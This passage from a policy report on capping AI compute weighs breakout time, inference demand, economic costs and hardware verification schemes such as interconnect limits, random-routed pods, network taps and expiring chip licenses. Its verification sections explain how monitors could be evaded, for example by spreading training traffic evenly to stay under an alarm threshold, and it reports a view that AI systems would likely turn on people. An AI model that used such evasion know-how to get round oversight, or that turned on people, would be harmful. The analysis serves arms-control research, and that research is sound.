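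Dismantling existing chips would lengthen breakout time much faster, particularly if the factories closed too. The decade or more that Scher and colleagues mention applies only if governments decommission the supply chain along with the chips, because a state could restart an idle factory far sooner than it could rebuild one. Stopping data center construction would achieve less. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour, writing for ControlAI, which published *A Narrow Path*, reject a ban on new American data centers because it doesn't directly address the risk and people could still build dangerous AI. They would rather prohibit superintelligence.

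### Inference capacity

Even if governments could make all chips unable to train models, a state could still use them to run automated AI researchers. The researchers' discoveries would reduce the computation needed for a later training run, which the state could carry out on hidden chips or after removing the restrictions.

Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to stop training before any model could automate a substantial part of AI development. They write that once a model can, governments will also have to control inference, using more invasive measures. That point may be close. *AI breakout time* argues that GPT-6 can't yet improve itself without human help but will greatly speed up progress toward a system that can. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

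A limit on chips would have to be very low to keep the number of automated researchers small. If each one needs ten H100-equivalents, which is only a guess, the worked example's cap of 1.6 million chips would support 160,000 automated researchers. That is several times the number of people who can advance the frontier, which Scher estimates at tens of thousands. Holding the number of automated researchers to 10,000 would require a cap of 100,000 chips. A model that ran on one chip instead of ten would allow ten times as many researchers under the same cap.

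The speed of research depends on compute for experiments as well as the number of copies, because the copies need to test their ideas, some of them at large scale. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research. If compute is the main constraint, stopping training on all large clusters would slow automated researchers considerably, and a separate inference limit would add little. If it isn't, they could do a good deal of useful work on the clusters of 16 chips that MIRI's agreement leaves unmonitored, and the case for limiting inference itself would be much stronger.

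A government could limit inference by capping the total capacity available for it. This is nearly the same as a cap on chips, and it would reduce ordinary services along with research. The cap would also need a unit that reflects memory as well as FLOP/s.

Aguirre would limit each AI system to 10²⁰ FLOP/s but allow any number of systems. Under that rule, 14 million American chips could run 140 systems at the maximum speed. If those systems worked on the same research problem, they would look much like one larger system. *Keep the Future Human* defines an AI system to include connected networks and other software, so Aguirre would probably count them together. But inspectors would have to notice the connection, and research teams can exchange results through a shared document.

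Scher describes two ways to control how chips are used without limiting their number. Inspectors could monitor the content of inference for forbidden research, or chips could be made to run only approved models. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than closely monitoring people. But inspectors who read a model's work would still see its customers' requests, and they might struggle to tell research on better AI from other programming.

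Scher proposes both measures to verify a ban on research, so any gain in breakout time has to be inferred. Monitoring would mostly help rivals notice a breakout sooner, and would not slow a state that had expelled the inspectors. A list of approved models could slow such a state if the restriction were built into the chips and hard to remove. But if the list included a model that was good at AI research, the state could use it for a breakout immediately.

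### The share of compute used for research

Some participants in the 2026 debate on pacing AI would limit the compute that developers use to improve their models, but not the compute used for inference. Under the auditing system that Dean and Larsen describe, for example, a company might spend 20 percent of its compute on improving its models instead of 66 percent. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes several layers of restrictions, starting with a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for internal research and development. Its author thinks the cap would slow algorithmic progress with less harm than taxes on AI use, bans on new data centers or six-month pauses in training.

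Both proposals aim mainly to slow AI development, but they might indirectly preserve some breakout time by keeping permitted models further from a decisive system and slowing the fall in *F*. Companies and governments might accept such a limit sooner than a cap on chips because customers keep their services.

A percentage limit loses much of its effect while total compute is growing. If a company with a million chips cuts its research share from 66 to 20 percent, its research chips fall from 660,000 to 200,000. But if its total compute triples every year, 20 percent will again amount to 660,000 chips after about 13 months, or after about ten months at the fourfold yearly growth that OpenAI recently had. A fixed cap on research compute, such as the one in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, avoids this problem, though better algorithms would still let researchers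 do more with the same chips.

The line between internal research and serving customers is also easy to blur. A cap on internal research might not cover an outside company that rents the same models to do AI research and sells the results back to the developer. Auditors would have to ask what each large customer was doing, which would bring back many of the privacy problems of monitoring inference.

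Even if every company obeyed, the limit would increase the compute overhang, the installed compute that would speed up AI development if restraint ended. A state whose companies used 66 percent of their chips for research could increase its research compute by half if it abandoned the limit and diverted the rest to research. If they used 20 percent, it could multiply its research compute by five, and automated researchers could start running on many of the diverted chips the same day.

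## What would a cap cost when demand for inference is growing fast?

The limits that lengthen breakout time most would also take capacity from people who use AI every day. How much they would lose depends on how far demand exceeds what a capped stock of chips can supply.

### How fast demand is growing

AI models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies usually measure inference in tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second by May 2026. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion a second. Both counts had been growing about tenfold a year, while the world's hardware capacity for running a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year.

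Providers served all the tokens that Exponential View counted, although these rates suggest a coming shortage. If tokens grew tenfold and capacity grew 3.4-fold, each unit of capacity must have handled about three times as many tokens as a year earlier. Smaller and more efficient models probably explain most of this increase, though companies may also have moved some chips from research to inference. Falling prices also encouraged extra use, so demand at constant prices may have grown less than tenfold.

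There are signs of scarcity anyway. Anthropic has cut customers' quotas at peak hours and given them incentives to work at other times. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet full demand.

Revenue is better evidence of demand than token counts, because customers pay only for tokens they think are worth the price. Epoch AI found that after reaching $1 billion a year, OpenAI's revenue grew 3.4-fold annually and Anthropic's grew tenfold, though Anthropic's growth slowed to sevenfold from July 2025. Both companies spend much of their money on compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

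Some of the demand comes from AI companies themselves. OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices outside customers pay. A deterrence regime would have little reason to protect this kind of inference, since it speeds up AI research.

On the supply side, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, puts spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at some $670 billion in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP. Worldwide spending is close to $1 trillion. Chip production also depends on scarce high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts at 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components. An American data center takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips. Grid capacity, permitting rules and political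 opposition are becoming tighter constraints.

A cap looser than these physical limits would cost nothing, because nobody could build up to it. The physical limits may also tighten. Growth in the computing power added each quarter has already slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year now, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI expects that once the top developers use most of the world's chips, their computing power will be unable to grow faster than total chip production. Some of the slowdown a cap would cause might therefore happen anyway.

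### What a deep cut would leave

The worked example's cap of 1.6 million H100-equivalents would remove nearly nine-tenths of the chips the United States had at the end of 2025. Whether that would end ordinary AI services depends on how long the requests are.

A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole input at once, and its speed is limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. During decoding, it writes one token at a time, and its speed is limited by memory bandwidth because the chips have to read the model and the stored conversation from memory again for each token. A data center can save time by using arithmetic units that are idle during decoding to start on the next batch of inputs, but long inputs still take up far more capacity than short ones.

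Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens per second the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Epoch AI adjusted its theoretical model using 111 benchmark runs, which implied that chips achieve about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth. The Blackwell chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI compute, or some 8 million H100-equivalents, so a country at the example's cap would have about a fifth of the Blackwell chips' capacity.

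| Input and output per request | All Blackwell chips, end of 2025 | One country at the example's cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion output tokens a second | 4 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 tokens (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 tokens (long agent task) | 500 million | 100 million |

If all the tokens processed worldwide in May 2026 had belonged to general requests, models would have output about 560 million tokens a second. A single country at the cap could have supplied seven times that if it kept only its best chips, ran them around the clock and did no training or research. Even then, demand growing tenfold a year would use up the spare capacity in about ten months.

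Demand from agents would exceed the cap much sooner. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI estimates that if the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it that intensively, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With the longest requests, a country at the cap could supply half of the low estimate or a fortieth of the high one.

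The loss from agents that a cap would keep from running could eventually be much larger. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Those agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do now. It is less clear whether there is enough useful work for them.

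A deep cut would therefore spare chatbots for a while, and the economy would mainly lose the use of agents. Those agents could also work as automated AI researchers in a breakout, so rivals worry most about the capacity that customers value most.

### Three years under a frozen stock

Governments could instead freeze compute at its current level. Let *d* be the yearly growth in demand for tokens at today's prices, *h* the yearly growth in hardware capacity, and *e* the yearly growth in the tokens that each unit of capacity can serve. If supply meets demand at the start, then after *t* years customers want

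(*d* / (*h* × *e*))ᵗ

tokens for each one that companies can supply.

The table uses 3 for *e*, the rate implied by the token counts, and 3.4 for *h* without a cap. A cap on the number of chips still lets owners replace old chips with faster ones. The table assumes that this raises average speed 1.5-fold a year, the rate of hardware improvement given in *From AGI to ASI*. A cap on total FLOP/s sets *h* to 1.

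| Rule | Tokens supplied after 3 years (today = 1) | Tokens wanted per token supplied, if demand grows 10-fold a year | If demand grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1,060 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Number of chips frozen | 91 | 11 | 1.4 |
| Total FLOP/s frozen | 27 | 37 | 4.6 |
| Total FLOP/s frozen, no more efficient models | 1 | 1,000 | 125 |

The supply of computing power would still grow 91-fold if the number of chips were frozen, and customers would hardly notice a shortage if demand grew fivefold a year. Companies already replace their chips with faster ones. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 percent more chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled. Those third-quarter shipments totaled 2 million H100-equivalents, more than a whole country could have in the worked example. A cap on chip numbers would leave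 customers less short of computing power than a cap on FLOP/s because it lets computing power grow, but that growth also shortens breakout time.

A cap on total FLOP/s would be less strict in practice than the table suggests. Li's figures imply that each unit of compute supported 1.8 times as many agents after a year. If owners could keep replacing chips with ones that had the same arithmetic speed but better memory, three more years of gains at that rate would reduce the shortage from 37-fold to about sevenfold. The gains would probably slow, because faster memory doesn't help much with prefill. Regulators could also limit memory bandwidth, which would make the cap stricter for both customers and rivals.

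The last row of the table is a problem for a regime that also restricts AI research. Many of the discoveries that shorten breakout time also reduce the compute needed to run models, and under a cap on FLOP/s these savings would be the main source of new supply. Governments could allow research on inference efficiency and ban the rest, if inspectors could distinguish the two. Demand would probably also grow more slowly if models stopped improving, so a 1,000-fold shortage is very unlikely.

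Customers would experience much of the shortage as higher prices. How far prices rise depends on how much people cut their use of AI in response. If a 1 percent price increase reduces use by 1 percent, the price has to rise 37-fold to close a 37-fold gap. If the same increase reduces use by 2 percent, a sixfold rise is enough. Axios describes a Jevons paradox in AI, in which computing gets cheaper but use grows so fast that total spending still rises. This suggests that demand responds strongly to price, which makes the sixfold rise more likely, though some of the growth in use came from better models.

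### Who would pay

Users could face higher prices or lower quality. Epoch AI expects that if compute ran short, companies would reserve their largest models for valuable work such as coding, and most people would use smaller ones. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI thinks everyday users would not lose much, because small models soon match the quality of today's best. That would be less likely to hold if a cap were combined with strict research limits.

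Companies could also ration tokens without raising the price, as Anthropic did with its peak-hour quotas. This is easier on people with little money, but it can make a hospital wait behind someone using AI for entertainment.

A freeze and a cut would affect data center owners in nearly opposite ways. A freeze would make existing chips scarcer and more valuable, a windfall for the five American companies that own 71 percent of them. Chip makers and construction firms would lose future orders. OpenAI and Anthropic would pay higher rents because they own very little of their hardware.

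A cut would destroy the value of many data centers. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At that ratio, the 12.4 million that the United States would have to shut down used about 13.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion, so replacing that capacity would cost roughly $500 billion. Owners would lose less than that because they had written off part of the cost and could use some of the buildings for other purposes, but they have bought many more chips since, which would add to the loss.

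Some of the loss would reach lenders. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow, use savings or raise money from shareholders. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that developers often have to arrange loans before construction, so a delay adds interest and can make a deal fail. If governments gave several years' notice of a cap, companies could at least stop borrowing for data centers they would never run.

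A freeze would keep countries with few data centers dependent on others. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation when Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote. If each country's cap matched its existing stock, their companies would have to rent scarce compute from abroad.

### What the growth figures measure

The best-known estimate of AI's economic importance comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. According to Epoch AI, the bank calculated that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40 percent of the total. This doesn't show that a cap would reduce US growth by a percentage point every year.

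The estimate measures growth in spending on items such as data centers and equipment, not what people gain from using AI. If companies spent the same amount every year, this investment would add nothing to growth, even though the number of data centers would keep increasing. Many AI chips also come from abroad, and the national accounts subtract imports separately. Over time, some of the workers and money freed by a cap would move to other industries.

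In its first year, however, a cap could cost more than one percentage point of GDP. Big technology companies' spending on AI is about 2 percent of GDP, so if most of it stopped suddenly and nothing replaced it, total spending would fall by almost as much. GDP would fall by less than spending because imports would fall too. A cap on the number of chips would reduce spending less, because companies would keep buying replacements.

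The lasting cost would come from work that AI no longer did, which can be roughly estimated from what customers pay for compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, shutting down 13.5 gigawatts would remove services worth about $320 billion a year, or 1 percent of US GDP. Accounting for older chips, which earn less per megawatt, would lower this estimate. But customers who value AI at more than its price would lose more than they had been paying, and the estimate leaves out all future growth.

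Lost future growth could be far larger than the other costs of a cap. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the economy in the Plan A scenario is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, despite a deliberate slowdown. The average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a passage from the scenario quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. If anything like this is possible, a strict cap would soon cost more each year than the whole economy produces today. If AI is closer to an ordinary industry, the cost might stay at a few percent of GDP.

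### What a local ban can show

Bans on building data centers provide some evidence about part of a cap's cost. A town or state can refuse planning permission or a grid connection, but the chips already there can keep running and companies can still build elsewhere. Even the ban on new American data centers that Leahy and Alfour argue against would let owners put faster chips into existing buildings.

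Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled what delays cost the owner of a 100-megawatt American data center worth roughly $10 billion over its life:

| Change | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |

They warn that the trends are more reliable than any particular figure. Still, a one-year delay costs the owner only about 5 percent of the project's value. At $38 billion a gigawatt, the $670 billion that American technology companies are spending in 2026 would build nearly 18 gigawatts. Delaying all of it by a year would cost the owners about $95 billion, or 0.3 percent of US GDP. That estimate is probably too high, since some of the $670 billion goes to leases, power contracts and maintaining existing systems.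 Pausing construction temporarily would cost investors much less than shutting down sites that already work.

The same model shows how easily projects could move to another country. The United States ranks near the top of the ten countries in the study, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A local ban therefore mostly shows what it costs to build somewhere else. Customers might hardly notice the ban, because they can use a data center in another country, and in that case it would do little to limit the world's compute.

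Under a global cap, owners could not avoid the limit by moving to another country, so prices would rise for everyone. However, Phillips-Robins and colleagues say delays are so expensive partly because a delayed company loses its lead over competitors, and a cap that delayed all companies equally would avoid that loss.

### Making a cap cheaper

Governments could reduce the cost of a cap by directing the remaining chips to where they are most useful. One way is to set a total and auction a permit for each unit of capacity. A company that could earn more from a chip than its competitors would bid more for the permit, or buy one later from another company. This would prevent low-value uses from occupying chips just because their owners got there first, though it would not reduce the shortage.

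Auctioning permits would also give the public some of the windfall from scarcity. If a cap doubled the rental price of compute, a 100-megawatt Blackwell site would earn about $2.4 billion more a year for the same output. If governments gave permits away, the owners would keep that money. Plan A uses tradable limits on compute and pays the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs, so the dividend is much of what Americans live on.

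Permit trading under a deterrence regime would need restrictions that an ordinary market doesn't. If a Chinese company could buy permits from an American one and install more chips, China's breakout time would shrink even though the world's total number of chips stayed the same. Trading would have to stay within each country, or at least within each country's limit. The highest bidders might also be frontier AI developers, whose chips would be the most useful in a breakout.

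A limit on research could help with the second problem and give customers more capacity. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggests requiring companies to use 80 percent of their compute for customers and 20 percent for research and development. OpenAI's 2025 split was about even, so this rule would have given its customers about 60 percent more capacity without new chips. But with demand growing tenfold a year, the extra capacity would last only about two and a half months. Rivals would also have to watch for companies suddenly moving chips back to research.

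Exemptions for hospitals, schools or scientific research would protect uses that can't compete in an auction. But a state that is breaking out can seize a hospital's chips as easily as anyone else's. If exempt chips don't count toward the cap, every exemption shortens breakout time, and companies have a reason to describe their work as medical or scientific. Reserving part of the capped total for these uses would be safer, even though it raises the price for everyone else.

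Governments could also let the cap rise. Plan A's tradable limit holds growth to one doubling a year. If total FLOP/s doubled and models became three times as efficient every year, supply would grow 216-fold in three years, compared with 27-fold under a freeze. If demand grew tenfold a year, customers would then want about 4.6 tokens for each one supplied, instead of 37 under a freeze. If demand grew fivefold a year, the rising cap would cause no shortage.

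Letting compute grow to meet demand for inference would shorten the breakout time. If compute doubled every year for three years, a computation that now takes 180 days would take 23, even without better algorithms. Plan A tries to offset this by making new data centers easy to destroy if the agreement collapses. Without that protection, a regime would have to choose between slower growth and less warning time.

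### The loss a cap might avert

A cap is worth its cost if

*Δp* × *L* > *C*,

where *Δp* is how much it reduces the probability of a catastrophe, *L* is the loss from that catastrophe, and *C* is the cost of the cap. Suppose a cap costs 2 percent of GDP for ten years, which adds up to a fifth of a year's output. If a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of 30 years' output, the cap has to reduce its probability by at least 0.7 percentage points. If the cap costs 20 percent of GDP a year, the reduction has to be almost 7 points. Thirty years of output is a very low value for an event that might kill everyone, and a higher value would justify a cap with a smaller effect.

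Supporters of strict limits think the danger is far larger than these thresholds. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. They report that he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even under Plan A. The plan's supporters also argue that slowing down would leave most people much better off than they are now. Kokotajlo believes that even if AI never improved beyond today's capabilities, it would transform society over 20 years as much as the internet did.

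In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) concedes that an effective treaty would probably be costly. Scher compares AI with CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that countries agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion when Scher spoke. Those figures compare annual sales with a company's value, but current spending on AI data centers is still about 100 times the size of the CFC market. The CFC phase-out shows that countries can give up a profitable technology, but not that they can give up one this large. Scher still favors stopping early because nobody knows how close dangerous AI is, and compares continuing to driving toward a cliff in fog.

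A cap would reduce only some of the risk that its supporters describe. Kokotajlo's estimates concern whole scenarios, including whether researchers learn to control AI, while a cap under deterrence mainly gives rivals a better chance of stopping a breakout. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a state attempts a breakout in the next decade, and that half of successful attempts end in catastrophe. If the cap raises the chance of stopping an attempt from 40 to 60 percent, it reduces the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. That would justify a cap costing 2 percent of GDP a year, but not 20 percent, unless *L* is much larger than 30 years of output.

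Critics can also argue that restraint can be dangerous too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, so catastrophic accidents would be more likely if those governments led the race. This is a good reason for democracies not to cap their own compute while China keeps building. It is a weaker objection to a cap that preserves the democracies' lead, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues also say there is no need to speed up AI construction overall.

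The economic objection is harder to answer because a fixed cap does more economic harm over time while its benefit falls. In the three-year example, a freeze on FLOP/s leaves customers wanting 3.3 tokens for each one supplied after one year, 11 after two and 37 after three. At Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress, the breakout computation also gets ten times shorter every year. Without effective limits on research, most of the benefit a frozen cap can provide comes in its first year, when it also does the least economic harm.

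## Can hardware controls slow conversion without limiting scale?

Governments could make civilian data centers slow to convert instead of capping the number of chips companies can have. In the formula for breakout time, that means raising the conversion time, *C*, rather than lowering the number of chips, *N*.

### Trading delay for chips

The table shows this report's own calculation of how many chips a state could keep in the worked example, where the project needs 10²⁸ FLOP and breakout must take at least 180 days. The last column gives the breakout time with the same number of chips if the project needs only a tenth of that compute.

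| Conversion time | Time left for computing | Largest permitted stock | Breakout time if 10²⁷ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days | 1.6 million | 18 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 3.2 million | 99 days |
| 150 days | 30 days | 9.6 million | 153 days |
| 159 days | 21 days | 14 million (the US stock at the end of 2025) | 161 days |
| 180 days | None | No cap needed | At least 180 days |

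The first 90 days of delay allow only 1.6 million more chips, while the next 60 allow another 6.4 million. Avoiding cuts to the American stock therefore requires a conversion time close to the full 180 days.

The bigger advantage of a delay, shown in the last column, is that it doesn't depend on governments' estimate of the project's size, whereas a cap gives very little protection if they overestimate it. A delay also remains more effective than a cap as chips and algorithms improve. If the American stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, the computation would take 8 days instead of 21, and lengthening the conversion time from 159 days to 172 would make up the difference.

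However, the formula assumes that the state does no useful computing until it has converted every site. In practice, it would start computing as soon as the first sites were ready. If the 14 million chips came into use at a steady rate over 159 days, the state would finish 10²⁸ FLOP after 81 days, with about half the chips converted. If 10²⁷ FLOP were enough, it would need only 26 days. A control therefore has to delay every site, including the first. A shortage of technicians, for example, would delay some sites, but the state could still convert the most useful ones right away.

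### Slowing a breakout or revealing it

Some controls slow forbidden work for as long as they stay in place. Others don't slow it but let rivals detect it. A state that wants to keep its project secret has to leave both kinds alone, but one that has decided to break out openly can expel the inspectors and remove the controls.

Let *P* be the time the computation would take without any controls, and let *s* be the factor by which a control slows it. The state can choose between removing the control and working around it, so

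*B* = the smaller of *C* + *P* and *s* × *P*.

For the American chips in the example, *P* is 21 days. Stretching that to 180 days would take a ninefold slowdown, or an 87-fold slowdown if the project needs only 10²⁷ FLOP. But if the state can remove the control in a month, breakout takes at most 51 days, however large the slowdown. A large slowdown is valuable mainly because it forces the state to break out openly.

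### Interconnect limits

Developers train a large model by running many copies of it at once, each on different data. At every step, each copy calculates how the model's parameters should change, and the copies must combine these adjustments, called gradients, before they continue. A copy that serves customers answers prompts without exchanging data with the other copies. An interconnect limit restricts traffic between groups of chips to a rate high enough for answers but far too low for gradients.

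Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project supervised by MIRI's Scher, estimate the bandwidth needed to train and to serve DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up about 1.3 TB, so if a training step lasts ten seconds, each group of chips has to exchange more than 100 GB a second. A rack of 72 chips serving text to customers needs only about 1.4 MB a second, roughly 100,000 times less.

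They then measured the traffic between two machines that each had two Nvidia A100 chips.

| Workload | Model | Traffic between machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 3.7B | 2–3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | Llama 3.1 8B | Bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | Bursts of about 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Wan2.2 | Less than for images |
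| Text generation | Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB/s |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose limiting traffic between machines to 1 MB/s. All the inference in their tests stayed under this limit once the models had loaded. The owner would install the inspectors' program on every machine to report how much data passed between them. This would take an engineering team a couple of person-weeks and need no new equipment. The limit could also work as a hard cap that blocks excess traffic.

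They did not measure how much a hard cap slows training, but they suggest a reasonable one might slow it a hundredfold. Their traffic figures allow a rough estimate. The ordinary training run exchanged a little over 10 TB, which takes about 1.4 hours at 2 GB/s and 116 days at 1 MB/s, about 2,000 times as long. The low-communication run used a method called DiLoCo to combine results only every 500 steps. It exchanged 100 GB, which would take 28 hours at 1 MB/s. A hard cap might therefore slow that run only about 20-fold.

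The alarm caught DiLoCo because it sent data in bursts. But the alarm's other threshold allows 2 GB an hour, so an operator could have spread the same 100 GB evenly over 50 hours without setting it off. The experiment used a small model on four chips, and the numbers could be quite different at frontier scale. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that real inference services use many more chips and may need more traffic than their tests did.

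The main problem they found for inference is loading models. At 1 MB/s, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take 12 days to load. Inspectors would have to allow occasional exceptions or let models in through a server that first checks them against an approved list.

A bigger weakness is that the program runs on the owner's machines, so the owner can easily falsify its reports. Amodo, an engineering company, has built a prototype that enforces the limit in hardware, using data processing units (network cards with their own processors) to restrict the traffic of each tray in a rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider its success further evidence that interconnect limits are practical, but they give no figures for how much the prototype slows training or inference.

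### Dividing a data center into pods

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* extends the idea to a whole data center. Lucid, which is developing the system, would divide the chips into pods of 72, each just large enough to serve a model with 6 trillion parameters, Lucid's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Each pod could exchange at most 125 MB a second with the outside, at least twice what Lucid expects the most demanding customers to need. A router would send each request to a random pod, which would make it hard for one pod to pass work to another.

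Suppose a state secretly tries to train a model ten times as large. By Lucid's estimate, training it takes at least 480 TB of memory, while a pod has about 30 TB. The state has to split the model into 16 stages on different pods and pass each token's intermediate results, about 32 kB, across 15 boundaries and back again. Only about one pod in 16 holds the right stage, so the state has to send everything 16 times on average before the random router delivers it to a useful place. Without the limit, a pod would process 12,000 tokens a second. The slowdown is therefore

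12,000 × 30 × 32,000 × 16 / 125,000,000 ≈ 1,500.

If the state can compress the intermediate results fourfold, the slowdown falls to about 370-fold. Lucid gives 350-fold as a conservative minimum and 1,000- to 10,000-fold as its central range. At a 350-fold slowdown, the American chips in the example would take 20 years instead of 21 days to perform 10²⁸ FLOP.

These estimates come from an AI research tool, and Lucid has not yet built the system or let anyone attack it. The slowdown might also fall to 25-fold if the owner could choose which pods each router serves and put the same stage on all of them, so Lucid would have inspectors reassign the pods at random from time to time. Even a 25-fold slowdown would stretch the 21 days to 17 months, so the design has a good deal of margin against a large secret training run.

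That margin could mean slower service for customers. An AI agent normally sends many requests in a row, and the chips that handled the last one still have the conversation in memory. With random routing, the next pod has to process the whole conversation again. For example, if an agent makes 20 requests and adds 5,000 tokens each time, the pods would process about a million input tokens instead of 100,000. Long inputs already take up most of the capacity that agents use, so this might be a serious problem, and Lucid acknowledges that it needs more research.

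Lucid thinks the greatest burden on developers would be moving everything except the model out of the pods. A model could still request a web search or run a program, but another machine would have to carry it out and send back the result. Lucid expects this to take only modest reengineering for ordinary text services, but it would be much more disruptive for researchers who test unusual code or inspect a model while it runs.

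### Network taps and re-execution

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya, describes a system in which the taps would give inspectors only a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about its contents. The owner would keep the data. Later, inspectors would choose some fingerprints at random, and the owner would have to enter the matching data into an isolated set of computers that would rerun the job. If the results differed, or the job had used a forbidden model, the inspectors would find out without seeing customers' messages.

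A small sample is enough to catch a large project. If inspectors check a share *q* of all jobs and the owner runs *k* forbidden ones, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

If inspectors re-run one job in a million, an owner who runs three million forbidden jobs has a 95 percent chance of being caught. Re-running every job would be pointless because it would take as much computing as the original work.

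Re-execution works only if faithfully repeating a computation gives the same answer. Chips often round differently when they add the same numbers in a different order, and a language model may then choose a different word. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by using whole numbers, and shows that computers correctly sharing the work get exactly the same result as a single reference computer. It doesn't test a method for catching falsified work. Lucid adds that developers might also have to redesign models and the software around them to remove other sources of randomness.

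Network taps look affordable. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on the cables leaving a data center would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price, and optical taps on internal traffic about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. For a one-gigawatt site costing $38 billion, that would be less than $4 million for the outgoing cables and $76 million to $570 million for internal traffic. Stock exchanges already use similar devices. Copper links inside racks are harder to tap because the device has to decode the signal and send it on, and Cankaya expects it would take at least a year before suitable devices could be manufactured.

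Cankaya aims for the complete system to cost less than 10 percent of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 percent, and to take weeks or months to retrofit. These are design goals, and *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working toward them. The United Nations brief suggested in 2025 that inspectors could verify how much compute goes to training and inference, either already or soon. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools are still not ready and that pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Both may be right, since checking a cooperative company's totals is much easier than catching a government that is trying to cheat.

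Taps reveal a breakout but don't slow it. Cankaya designed the system for a "covert adversary", one that wants to cheat without being noticed and so must avoid even one mistake. A state that no longer minds being noticed can unplug the taps and keep computing. Its rivals would see the fingerprints stop, perhaps within a day. If that cut detection time from four weeks to one day, the required breakout time in the example could fall from 180 days to 153, and the cap could rise from 1.6 million chips to 1.9 million. This gain is modest compared with what a long conversion delay could offer.

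A mismatch is also harder to interpret than silence, because a hardware fault or an error in the inspectors' software can cause one, and a cheater can blame either. Cankaya proposes that both sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly thorough investigations. These would reduce the risk of attacking over a malfunction, but they would add to the response time.

### Licenses that expire

A chip could also contain a lock that stops it from working unless the chip regularly receives a new digital license. If a state broke out, the others would refuse to renew its licenses. The state could use its chips until the current licenses ran out, but would then have to defeat the lock to keep using them.

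This reverses the usual order of a breakout, because the computing starts at once and the delay comes later. The license period therefore has to be much shorter than the computation. A state would naturally choose to break out just after a renewal. Under the example's assumptions, the 14 million American chips could then perform the following computations before their licenses expired:

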